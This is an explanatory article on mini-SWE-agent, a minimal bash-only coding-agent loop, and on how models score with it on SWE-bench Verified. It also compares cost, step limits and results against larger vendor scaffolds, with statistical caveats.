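# mini-SWE-agent: a minimal bash-only coding agent and what its scores show

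## How mini-SWE-agent works

mini-SWE-agent is an open-source program that lets a large language model repair software by typing commands into bash, the standard Linux command line. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford released it in July 2025. The same team had already built SWE-bench, a test of whether language models can fix real bugs, and SWE-agent, a more elaborate program for the same work. The core of mini-SWE-agent is a loop of about 100 lines of Python. The team runs every model on its "bash-only" leaderboard with this one loop, in order to compare the models and not the software around them.

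A language model only produces text, so to change a file it needs a program that sends it the task, runs the commands in its replies and returns the results. This program is called a scaffold, or harness, and the model and scaffold together make up an agent. Some scaffolds are very large, whereas mini-SWE-agent's has only one tool, bash. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven scaffolds and counted 43 tools in Anthropic's Claude Code and roughly 1.1 million lines of Rust in OpenAI's Codex.

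### The test it runs on

The bash-only leaderboard uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from the original benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The tasks come from GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code. Users there report bugs as "issues", and developers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix changes 33 of them.

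The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but does not see the tests. After the agent submits a change, the grader applies it and runs two groups of tests: those that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after, which check whether the change broke other code. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. A model's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

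Many of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from the machine-learning library scikit-learn whose tests required a deprecation warning with exact wording that the issue didn't give. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and dropped any task in which at least one of them saw a serious flaw. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified come from the rest. Most of these are small. The screeners estimated that an experienced developer would need under 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) lists 231 tasks, nearly half, from the web framework Django.

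### From special tools back to a plain shell

In 2024 the team believed that models needed help with the command line. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) observed in *SWE-agent* that a Linux shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file and gives no warning after a bad edit. They reasoned that because programmers work faster in an editor made for people, a model might work better through an interface made for models, which they called an agent-computer interface. Its search commands returned at most 50 hits and suggested a narrower query if there were more. Its file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. Its edit command replaced a range of lines, ran a syntax checker on the result and discarded the edit if it had introduced an error. With the models of that year, these tools clearly outperformed a plain shell.

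A year later, the same people doubted that the tools were still necessary. When mini-SWE-agent launched, the SWE-bench team (2025) wrote that scaffolds had once needed to work around models that repeated failed commands unchanged, treated a command with no output as if it had never run, and could not get whitespace right in their edits. AI companies had since spent heavily on training models to act as agents. The project's README, *Mini SWE Agent*, asks whether an agent 100 times simpler could work nearly as well. The best model scored 65% at launch.

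### The loop

In a post on GPT-5, SWE-bench printed the whole agent class of version 1 together with the settings for the benchmark. The agent's entire memory is one list of messages, and a run comes down to this:

```
messages = [system prompt, task prompt]
repeat:
    stop if calls >= 250 or cost >= $3
    send messages to the model; append its reply
    find the single bash block in the reply
    run that block in a fresh subshell
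    stop if the output starts with the submission string
    append the output
```

The system prompt requires every reply to have a section headed THOUGHT, in which the model explains its reasoning, followed by exactly one block of bash code. The task prompt contains the issue and a long set of instructions. Before each call, the loop checks the number of calls and the money spent so far against the two limits, so the last call can bring total spending slightly above $3.

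To find the command, the code searches the reply for text between a line of three backticks with the word "bash" and a closing line of three backticks. It accepts the reply if there is exactly one such block. The prompt allows only one command in the block, or several joined with "and" or "or" operators, but the code does not check how many commands the block contains. In a run reproduced in Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, the model wrote a Python script and ran it on a separate line of the same block, and the code accepted the reply.

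The command then runs for up to 60 seconds inside a container, an isolated copy of a Linux system that holds the repository. The model receives the command's return code, which is zero on success, and its printed output. If the output exceeds 10,000 characters, the model receives only the first 5,000 and the last 5,000, with a count of the characters left out and advice to try a narrower command. This works well for test logs, which usually end with a summary, but less well for long source files, because the model has to run more commands to read the missing middle in pieces.

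Some mistakes do not end the run. If a reply contains no bash block, or more than one, the loop appends a message with the number of blocks it found and a reminder of the format. If a command exceeds its time limit, the loop kills it and appends whatever the command had printed, with a request to avoid programs that wait for input. Either mistake uses up one step, but the model receives the message on its next call and can try something else.

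The loop stops only when the agent submits its work or the run reaches a limit. A run that reaches a limit returns an empty string instead of a patch, even if the container already holds a correct fix. By contrast, SWE-agent in 2024 automatically submitted the existing edits when a run went over budget.

### One bug from start to finish

In an invented example, a small library has a function `truncate(text, width)` that shortens a string and adds three dots. A user reports that `truncate("hello world", 8)` returns 11 characters, which is too long.

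The model first runs `grep -rn "def truncate" .`, which searches all files and finds the function in `textkit/format.py`. It then runs `cd textkit`, which returns 0, indicating success. But the next command, `cat format.py`, fails with "No such file or directory" because each command starts in a new subshell at the top of the repository, so the `cd` no longer applies. The model then runs `cat textkit/format.py`, which prints the file, including the faulty line that keeps the first `width` characters and then adds the dots as extra characters.

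Before changing anything, it calls the function from a one-line Python command, which prints 11 and so confirms the report. It edits the file with `sed`, a standard utility for replacing text:

```
sed -i 's/text\[:width\]/text[:width - 3]/' textkit/format.py
```

The command prints nothing. The model runs its one-line check again and gets 8, as it should. Then it tries a width of 2 and gets 13, because Python reads the negative number in `text[:-1]` as "all but the last character". A second `sed` command repairs this case too, and another check gives lengths of 8 and 2. For its eleventh and last command, the model copies a line from the prompt:

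```
echo COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT && git add -A && git diff --cached
```

This prints the submission string, then gathers all changes and prints them as a patch. The loop recognises the string on the first line, stops, and returns the rest:

```
-    return text[:width] + "..."
+    return (text[:max(width - 3, 0)] + "...")[:width]
```

The list now holds 24 messages. `git add -A` also picks up new files, so a scratch script left in the repository would have been included in the patch. The patch resolves the task only if it passes tests that the model never saw. If the project's developers had written a test requiring an error for widths below 3, this sensible fix would fail.

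### What the simplicity costs

Because bash is the only tool, nothing needs to be installed in the container. Version 1 works with any model that can write text, since it doesn't require a special interface for tools. But editing files through bash is clumsy. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that a model with only a shell either rewrites a whole file for a small change or uses `sed`, which is awkward for edits of several lines and reports nothing when an edit goes wrong. mini-SWE-agent has no syntax checker to catch such errors, so the model has to find them by running the code.

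Running each command separately solves a problem in the team's earlier work. Most agents kept one shell session open and pasted commands into it. According to mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ*, this made it hard to tell when a command had finished, and every rule the developers tried was unreliable. A bad command could also kill the session, and interrupting one could garble the output of later commands. Separate commands avoid these problems, and moving from a laptop to a container only means replacing one function call with another. However, changes of directory and environment variables are lost after each command. The FAQ recommends setting them at the start of every command that needs them, which some models, including Claude, do unprompted. Files on disk do persist, so a model can save settings in a file and load them again.

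The third choice is linear history: the loop only ever adds to the list of messages and never shortens or rewrites it. Researchers who open the log of a run therefore see exactly what the model saw, which helps with debugging and makes the log usable as training data. But the model has no memory between calls, so it reads the whole list again every time. Suppose that the opening prompt and each later step add 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model reads 1,000 tokens on its first call, 2,000 on its second and 50,000 on its fiftieth. In total that is

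1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,000 × (50 × 51) / 2 = 1,275,000 tokens,

or about 1.3 million, for a conversation only 50,000 tokens long. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 steps would take about 5 million. In practice the bill is lower than this suggests. Many providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, and a list that only grows at the end always does. Barbaste and colleagues found that mini-SWE-agent marks its messages for such a discount when it calls Anthropic's models.

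A long history may also distract the model. SWE-agent kept only the last five outputs in full and reduced each older one to a single line. When Yang and colleagues switched this off, the share of tasks resolved fell from 18% to 15%. The difference was nine tasks out of 300, and the test used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about later models.

The model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, also sets a hard limit, and mini-SWE-agent has no way to handle a conversation that outgrows it. The truncation rule keeps each output to about 2,500 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, but 250 outputs of that size would fill 625,000 tokens, nearly five times the window of GPT-4 Turbo. Runs on SWE-bench rarely get that long, since most models that solve a task do so in fewer than 50 steps. For longer work, *You don't need long context* (2026)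 describes a generalised version of the agent in which the model writes a recap of its progress, then continues in a new conversation from the original task and the recap.

### What "100 lines" counts

The 100-line figure covers the agent class, which is the loop above with its limits and error handling. It leaves out the code that calls the models and the code that runs commands in a container, which the team put at another 100 lines or so at launch. Willison put the full package at about 9,000 lines of Python in February 2026, and Barbaste and colleagues put it at about 5,000 in July. Even the lower count is about 50 times the 100-line figure. Barbaste and colleagues warn that their figures are approximate and depend on how one counts, which probably explains the gap more than any shrinkage does. The package supports several kinds of container and several ways of connecting to the models,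 and it includes a command-line program and a viewer for past runs, but none of this makes the loop itself more complicated.

The prompt matters more for interpreting scores. In the SWE-bench settings it is itself longer than 100 lines, and much of it is advice on how to fix a bug. It recommends reading the relevant files, writing a script that reproduces the problem, editing the source, running the script again, and then testing edge cases. It also gives example commands for creating a file, replacing text with `sed`, and viewing a range of lines by number. The prompt therefore includes some of the guidance that SWE-agent had built into its tools. A bash-only score measures how a model performs when given this advice, so even a model that would not have thought to reproduce a bug first has been advised to do so.

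### Version 2

Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracts the model's commands from ordinary text. Version 2, as the leaderboard uses it, relies on tool calling, an interface through which the model returns a structured request with the command in its own field. This prevents a class of extraction errors. In version 1, for instance, if a model tried to write a documentation file that contained a code block, the search for the command would stop at the inner backticks and cut the command short.

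The meaning of a step also changed slightly. Version 1 allowed a single command block per reply, whereas *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), a study that used the agent, describes one or more commands per reply. The version 2 code that Barbaste and colleagues print goes through a list of commands. For the leaderboard, the team also stopped setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. It had previously been set to zero for models that allowed it. SWE-bench warns on its leaderboard page that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

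Later releases added limits on total running time and on consecutive malformed replies. Without the second limit, a model that could not produce the right format would keep failing until the run reached its step or cost limit.

### Stated limitations, and who uses it

The FAQ for version 1 lists three limitations. The agent has no tools besides bash, its commands have to be parsed from text, and no state carries over from one command to the next. The FAQ says none of these is a problem in practice, citing high scores on SWE-bench. Those scores are fair evidence for tasks like those in SWE-bench, which are short and start in the right directory, but weaker evidence for other work. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave the agent a limit of 120 commands on a different kind of task and found that models tended to use them all exploring and submit nothing. Adding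 the number of commands used so far to every output fixed this. The developers recommend SWE-agent to people who want to experiment with tools or with ways of shortening the history.

The README lists Meta, NVIDIA, IBM, Princeton and Stanford among the agent's users. Much of the published use is in evaluation. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had nine models rebuild whole programs from the finished executable and its documentation. They chose mini-SWE-agent because other benchmarks already used it as a baseline and because such a thin scaffold interferes little with a comparison of models. They also used it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compile the original programs and write the tests for the benchmark. Meridian Labs' *Mini SWE Agent* packages the agent for Inspect, a framework for evaluating language models. The scaffold in *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), which lets a model write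 its own tools as it works, takes most of its prompt from mini-SWE-agent.

These projects use the same loop, but sometimes with different settings. The study of bug reports stopped each run after 75 steps, while ProgramBench allowed 1,000 steps and six hours. Two mini-SWE-agent scores can therefore come from runs with quite different limits.

The developers also recommend the agent for fine-tuning models on recorded runs and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. They argue that a model trained inside an elaborate scaffold may come to depend on that scaffold's tools, whereas bash is available almost everywhere.

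## Many models run with the same agent

The main SWE-bench leaderboard accepts any system that can produce a patch. Some entries are simple loops, some retrieve relevant code before the model starts, and some make several attempts and choose among them. A high score may come from a good model or from good software around it, and the ranking alone does not separate the two. The bash-only leaderboard changes only the model and keeps the agent, the prompt and the 500 tasks the same.

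### The rules

In 2025, each task had a limit of $3 and 250 steps. The dollar limit affected models unequally, because a model that cost five times as much per token reached $3 after a fifth as many tokens. This probably mattered little at the time, because successful runs were usually short.

Each entry lists the mini-SWE-agent release that produced it. A new release often doesn't affect the benchmark, because the package contains much besides the benchmark agent. The 2025 SWE-bench rules allowed general fixes and clearer prompt wording, but not tuning for higher scores.

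The change from release 1 to release 2 was larger, and two parts of it explain the SWE-bench team's warning about comparing scores from the two releases. Release 2 uses tool calling, so a model that often broke the old text format could score higher without being better at fixing bugs. It also uses the provider's default temperature instead of zero, which usually makes a model's output vary more. Measuring how much these changes matter would require running the same model on both releases.

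### The official scores, July 2025 to February 2026

Claude Sonnet 4 led with 65% when the leaderboard opened in July 2025. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists the official scores up to December 2025. Claude Opus 4 reached 67.6% in August, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 70.6% in September, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 74.2% on November 18. Claude Opus 4.5 passed it six days later with 74.4%. In February 2026 the team ran the current models again, and Opus 4.5 was still first in the top ten that Willison recorded, now with 76.8%.

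Both entries behind that last gain used the same model, but the November entry ran at medium reasoning effort and the February entry at high. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons in text before it acts. GPT-5.2 ran at high effort in both December and February and gained only one point, from 71.8% to 72.8%. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 60.0% to 70.8%, although it had already run in its reasoning mode in December, so other changes in the setup may have helped some models.

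The team rarely updates the leaderboard. In November 2026, the news list on the SWE-bench front page included no later bash-only results, but it didn't include the February run either.

### Vals AI's runs

Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, also uses mini-SWE-agent and has tested many more recent models. Its SWE-bench table, last updated on September 1, 2026, has 84 entries with this agent and four with vendor scaffolds. The mini-SWE-agent scores run from 7.8% for Cohere's Command A to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, which resolved 485 of the 500 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. Vals has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are close to the ceiling.

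With the same agent, successive versions of Claude Opus scored 76.4% (Opus 4.5), 78.2%, 82.0%, 88.6% and 97.0% (Opus 5). This rise could come from better models or from models that had seen more of the tasks in training, but not from a better scaffold.

Vals also breaks the scores down by the time that the human screeners thought an experienced developer would need:

| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Over 4 hours (3) | All 500 |
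|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 14% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% | 0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% | 97.0% |

The resolve rate rises most on tasks of one to four hours, where GPT-5 resolved 11 of 42 and Opus 5 resolved 38. But there are few such tasks, and of the 140 more tasks that Opus 5 resolved than GPT-5 overall, more than 80 were on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour. The three longest tasks are too few to support any conclusion.

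Costs vary even more than scores. Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task, or about $645 for the whole benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved only three fewer tasks and cost 10 cents per task, or about $50 in total. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93.0% at 4 cents per task. The most expensive entry, Mistral Medium 3.5, averaged $4.00 per task and scored 66.4%. That average exceeds the official $3 limit, so Vals must have used a different one.

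### The same model, tested twice

Several models appear in both sets of results, which gives a rough measure of how far a score depends on who runs the test.

| Model | SWE-bench team | Vals AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.0% | 33.6% | +7.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% (medium effort) | 60.8% | +1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% (medium) | 69.0% (high) | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (high) | 66.6% (thinking) | −3.4 |
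| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% (high) | 75.8% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.4% (high) | +2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 78.2% (thinking) | +2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (high) | 76.4% (thinking) | −0.4 |

Across the ten models in Willison's February list, the two operators' scores differ by 2.1 points on average. Vals has the lower score for eight of the ten, so neither operator's setup always gives higher scores. Differences this small can still reverse a close ranking. The SWE-bench team found Opus 4.5 ahead of its successor, Opus 4.6, by 1.2 points, while Vals found Opus 4.6 ahead by 1.8.

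Different settings explain some of these gaps. Vals AI's *GPT 5* lists the reasoning effort as high, whereas the SWE-bench team used the default, medium. According to Vals AI's *Gemini 3 Pro (11/25)* (2025), that model ran at high effort and a temperature of 1, while the official rules at the time called for a temperature of zero. Vals says it generally keeps the provider's defaults, but it did not for GPT-5, so its setting for GPT-5 mini is uncertain. The large gap for gpt-oss-120b may be related to how the agent receives commands. In the official run, from August 2025, the agent still searched the model's text for commands, and weaker models may have got the format wrong more often.

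Some benchmark designers now treat the effort setting as part of what they test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports each score for a combination of model, scaffold and effort. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a benchmark called DeepSWE that also runs mini-SWE-agent and has a separate entry for each effort level.

Chance accounts for some of the rest. If a model resolves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is

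√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For Gemini 3 Pro, with *p* = 0.764 and *n* = 500, this comes to 1.9 points, the margin Vals prints. A 95% interval is about twice as wide on each side, running from roughly 73% to 80%, and the official 74.2% lies well inside it. This formula measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of similar tasks. When two models face the same tasks, the choice of tasks affects both scores in much the same way, so the difference between them is somewhat more certain than their separate margins suggest. Still, a gap of one or two points on this leaderboard is weak evidence that one model is better.

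### Succeeding fast and failing slowly

In August 2025 the team examined how the scores and costs of GPT-5 and its smaller versions depend on the number of steps. GPT-5 scored about the same as Sonnet 4 and cost less. GPT-5 mini scored about five points lower than GPT-5 and cost less than a fifth as much. Its run over all 500 tasks took an hour and a half and cost $18, or 3.6 cents per task. GPT-5 nano cost about 1.5 cents per task but resolved only about a third of them.

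For each possible step limit, the team counted how many tasks a model would have resolved within it. A task counted as unresolved until the model submitted its patch, even if the model had already made the right edit and was still testing it. GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, whereas Sonnet 4 kept improving until around 100. A limit of 30 steps would have made GPT-5 look clearly better than Sonnet 4, although the two were nearly level at 250. The 250-step limit keeps the ranking from depending on which model works in fewer steps.

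Costs follow a pattern that SWE-bench describes as "agents succeed fast, but fail slowly". A model that finds the fix submits it and stops, while a model that is stuck tends to continue until it reaches a limit. For example, a hypothetical agent might solve 60 of 100 tasks for 10 cents each and spend the full $3 limit on each of the other 40. The successes would cost $6 and the failures $120. Cutting the limit to $1 would lower the total from $126 to $46 without losing any solutions. The effect is weaker in practice because real agents also submit wrong patches early, but an average cost per task is still hard to interpret without knowing the limits. A stronger model can also cost less than its token price suggests, because it has fewer long failures.

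### Switching models during a run

The loop is simple enough that the team could make the agent switch between models by changing one line. At every step, the agent chose at random whether to send the conversation to GPT-5 or Sonnet 4, so each model continued from a history that the other had partly written. On 50 randomly chosen tasks, SWE-bench found that the pair resolved 39, against 33 for Sonnet 4 alone and 32 for GPT-5 alone. The pair cost about 30 cents per task, which was between the costs of the two models alone. Most of the gains came within 50 steps, as with GPT-5, perhaps because either model could end the run by submitting.

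Fifty tasks are too few to establish a gain of this size. The standard error of each score is about six or seven points, so the 12-point lead over Sonnet 4 is within the range of chance. The team also tried four other combinations, and none of them beat its best member:

| Models | Resolved together (of 50) | Resolved alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 | 39 | 32, 33 |
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 32, 33, 29 |
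| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 32, 29 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 31 | 32, 32 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 20 | 32, 16 |

The best of five noisy results usually looks better than it is. When the team repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 strictly alternating, the pair resolved 333 of 500 tasks (66.6%). The two models' official scores correspond to 325 and 324 tasks. The apparent gain shrank from 12 percentage points to less than two, which is hard to distinguish from no gain. The result still suggests that either model could take over the other's half-finished work without much loss.

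### What a common agent can show

The design is good at detecting large differences between models that have only a shell. No choice of settings described here changes a score by anything close to the 89 points between Command A and Opus 5. The broad order also holds under stricter grading. When Yu and colleagues added harder tests, the bash-only scores fell (Opus 4.5 went from 74.4% to 58.0%), but none of the 29 models they list moved more than three places.

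Yang and colleagues go further in *ProgramBench* and argue that with so minimal an agent, differences in performance can be attributed directly to the models. This is too strong, because the same agent may not suit every model equally well. Epoch AI's SWE-bench setup adds two editing tools to bash, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, to match the two companies' APIs. A model that learned to edit files with such a tool may do worse when it has only `sed`. That would lower its bash-only score without affecting developers who use the model with its usual tools.

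A bash-only score also doesn't measure the best that a model can do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* gives GPT-5 a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, ten points above its official bash-only score. OpenAI used a different method, which according to the SWE-bench team generates many possible edits and selects the best. Reasoning effort and the choice of tasks may also explain some of the gap. Vals got 69.0% from GPT-5 with mini-SWE-agent at high reasoning effort, which closes four of the ten points. OpenAI also left out 23 of the 500 tasks, as Epoch AI notes. If GPT-5 had failed all of them, its score would have been about 71%. That leaves between two and six points that the scaffold could explain, and scores usually vary by about two points between operators. Narrowing this range would require running the same model with several scaffolds, which a single-agent leaderboard doesn't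 do.

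## The same model run with different agents

In 2024, the same model did clearly better with scaffolds that had specially designed tools. In most of the 2026 tests, mini-SWE-agent matches or slightly beats much larger scaffolds, with exceptions that depend on the model.

### What special tools added in 2024

Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench tasks. It resolved 54 of them (18.0%) with SWE-agent's tools and 33 (11.0%) with a plain shell. Both prompts included a demonstration, a worked example for the model to follow. Without the demonstration, SWE-agent fell to 16.3% and the plain shell to 7.3%. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points is the difference between SWE-agent with the demonstration and the shell without it. The gain was 7 points when both had the demonstration and 9 when neither did. Seven points is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the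 difference.

The editor mattered most. The score fell to 10.3% without the edit command, and it was 15.0% with the command but without its syntax checker. GPT-4 Turbo made at least one failed edit in more than half of its runs. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance dropped to 57.2% after one failure.

A badly designed search tool lowered the score. The agent scored 15.7% with no search tool, but 12.0% with one that showed results one at a time, because the model tended to page through every result until it used up its budget or context.

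Tools may still have helped a year later, when mini-SWE-agent came out. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% with SWE-agent, and Claude Sonnet 4 at 64.9% and 72.4%. The gap narrowed from 10.4 points to 7.5, but in both cases SWE-agent's failure rate was a little over a fifth lower than mini-SWE-agent's. According to the survey, the settings behind such scores do not always match, so part of each gap may come from something other than the tools.

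### Vendor scaffolds on the same tasks

Vals AI ran two models on SWE-bench Verified with both mini-SWE-agent and vendor scaffolds. Factory, in the last row, is a commercial coding agent.

| Model | Scaffold | Resolve rate | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
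| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*).

For Opus 4.8, the standard error of the gap is 2.1 points, so the 2.8-point gap is 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. For GPT-5.5 with Codex, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the 6.2-point gap is 2.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time.

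However, the Claude Code run cost about a third as much as the mini-SWE-agent run, and the Codex run about half as much. Both took about a quarter of the time. The vendor scaffolds may have used a lower reasoning effort or stopped sooner. The breakdown by difficulty fits this explanation. GPT-5.5 resolved 31 more tasks with mini-SWE-agent than with Codex, and 30 of them were tasks that the human screeners estimated at under an hour. On tasks of one to four hours, it resolved 21 of 42 with either scaffold. But low spending can't fully explain the lower scores, because Factory cost almost as much as mini-SWE-agent and scored no better than Codex.

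*SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on software that runs AI models for users, set effort to the maximum in every run. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 with both mini-SWE-agent and their developers' own agents, three times on each of 53 tasks. Both models scored 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent, while Sol scored 73.6% with Codex and Opus 5 scored 69.8% with Claude Code. Even the larger gap, 5.7 points, is only about one standard error. Sol used fewer output tokens with mini-SWE-agent than with Codex, but Opus 5 used more with mini-SWE-agent than with Claude Code.

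An earlier DeepSWE pilot had a similar result on ten tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. mini-SWE-agent matched or beat every vendor scaffold tested. Each task counts for ten points of the score, so the pilot can't rule out a moderate advantage for either side. DeepSWE also cautions that the workflow in mini-SWE-agent's prompt resembles the way the benchmark grades solutions, which could inflate the agent's scores, but that a model trained on a different editing tool may do worse with only bash.

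### Open-weight models and reruns

Larger tests exist for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published in October 2026, compares three such models on 642 tasks. It tests them with mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The last two are scaffolds with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
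|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six pairs of scaffolds differs significantly, and that pair doesn't include mini-SWE-agent. Inkling did clearly worse with Pi than with mini-SWE-agent. It solved 64 tasks with mini-SWE-agent that it failed with Pi, while the reverse was true of only 27. Pi has more tools than mini-SWE-agent, so a lack of tools can't explain the difference.

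Across all runs, the choice of scaffold explains 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and the model explains 2.7%. The model's share is small partly because all three models score close to the ceiling. The task explains 32%, and nearly all of the rest is variation between runs on the same task.

That variation makes single comparisons hard to trust. Liu and Han (2026) measured it in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold and counting how many tasks changed from pass to fail or back. They used seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the result on 13% of tasks in the median case. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

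Most of these changes cancel out in the total score. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. For Claude Opus 5.5 alone, Claude Code was 2 points ahead, whereas Vals AI found mini-SWE-agent ahead with Opus 4.8. The 2-point lead is not statistically significant once Liu and Han correct for the number of comparisons.

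The results for one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, show that a single run can mislead. In its first run on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, which would have counted as significant if the researchers had done only that run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. The researchers calculate that a test with 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points, so it could miss smaller real differences between scaffolds.

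### Similar scores at different costs

The choice of scaffold often changes the token cost more than the score. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million with Pi, but GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million with every scaffold. In that study, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds, so models had to run longer jobs in the background and spend time waiting for them. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), an earlier comparison of three scaffolds on 50 tasks, found a 40-fold difference in token cost and at most an 8-point difference in pass rate.

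A small scaffold can use more tokens than a larger one. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on the hard tasks, it took 141 steps with mini-SWE-agent and 104 with Claude Code. The extra steps outweighed the savings from shorter instructions, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds. With GLM-5.3 Flash, the two scaffolds took about the same number of steps, and mini-SWE-agent cost roughly half as much as Claude Code.

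### When the setup still changes the score

Some large score differences between scaffolds come from faults in how they connect to a model or a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a test by Zheng, Han and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In Liu and Han's own tests, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with the model Qwen3.8 27B. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On the larger task set, 34 OpenCode runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed.

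With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, so it isn't a worse scaffold in general. The two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. The same setting can also affect scaffolds differently. Turning off the reasoning that Qwen3.6 35B writes before it answers lowered mini-SWE-agent's score by 11 points on the hard tasks, while the scores with Claude Code and OpenCode rose slightly.

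Scores also depend on the test environment and token limit, since a missing package or a tight token limit can cause a failure in any scaffold. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, then retested key models and found that scores improved "significantly". Because it changed all three at once, the scaffold's share of the improvement is unknown.

*Just a wrapper?*, an analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, makes a much stronger claim for scaffolds. It uses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which typically runs each model with a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. Predicting accuracy from cost and benchmark alone explained about half of the variation, and adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In some cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth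 of the cost.

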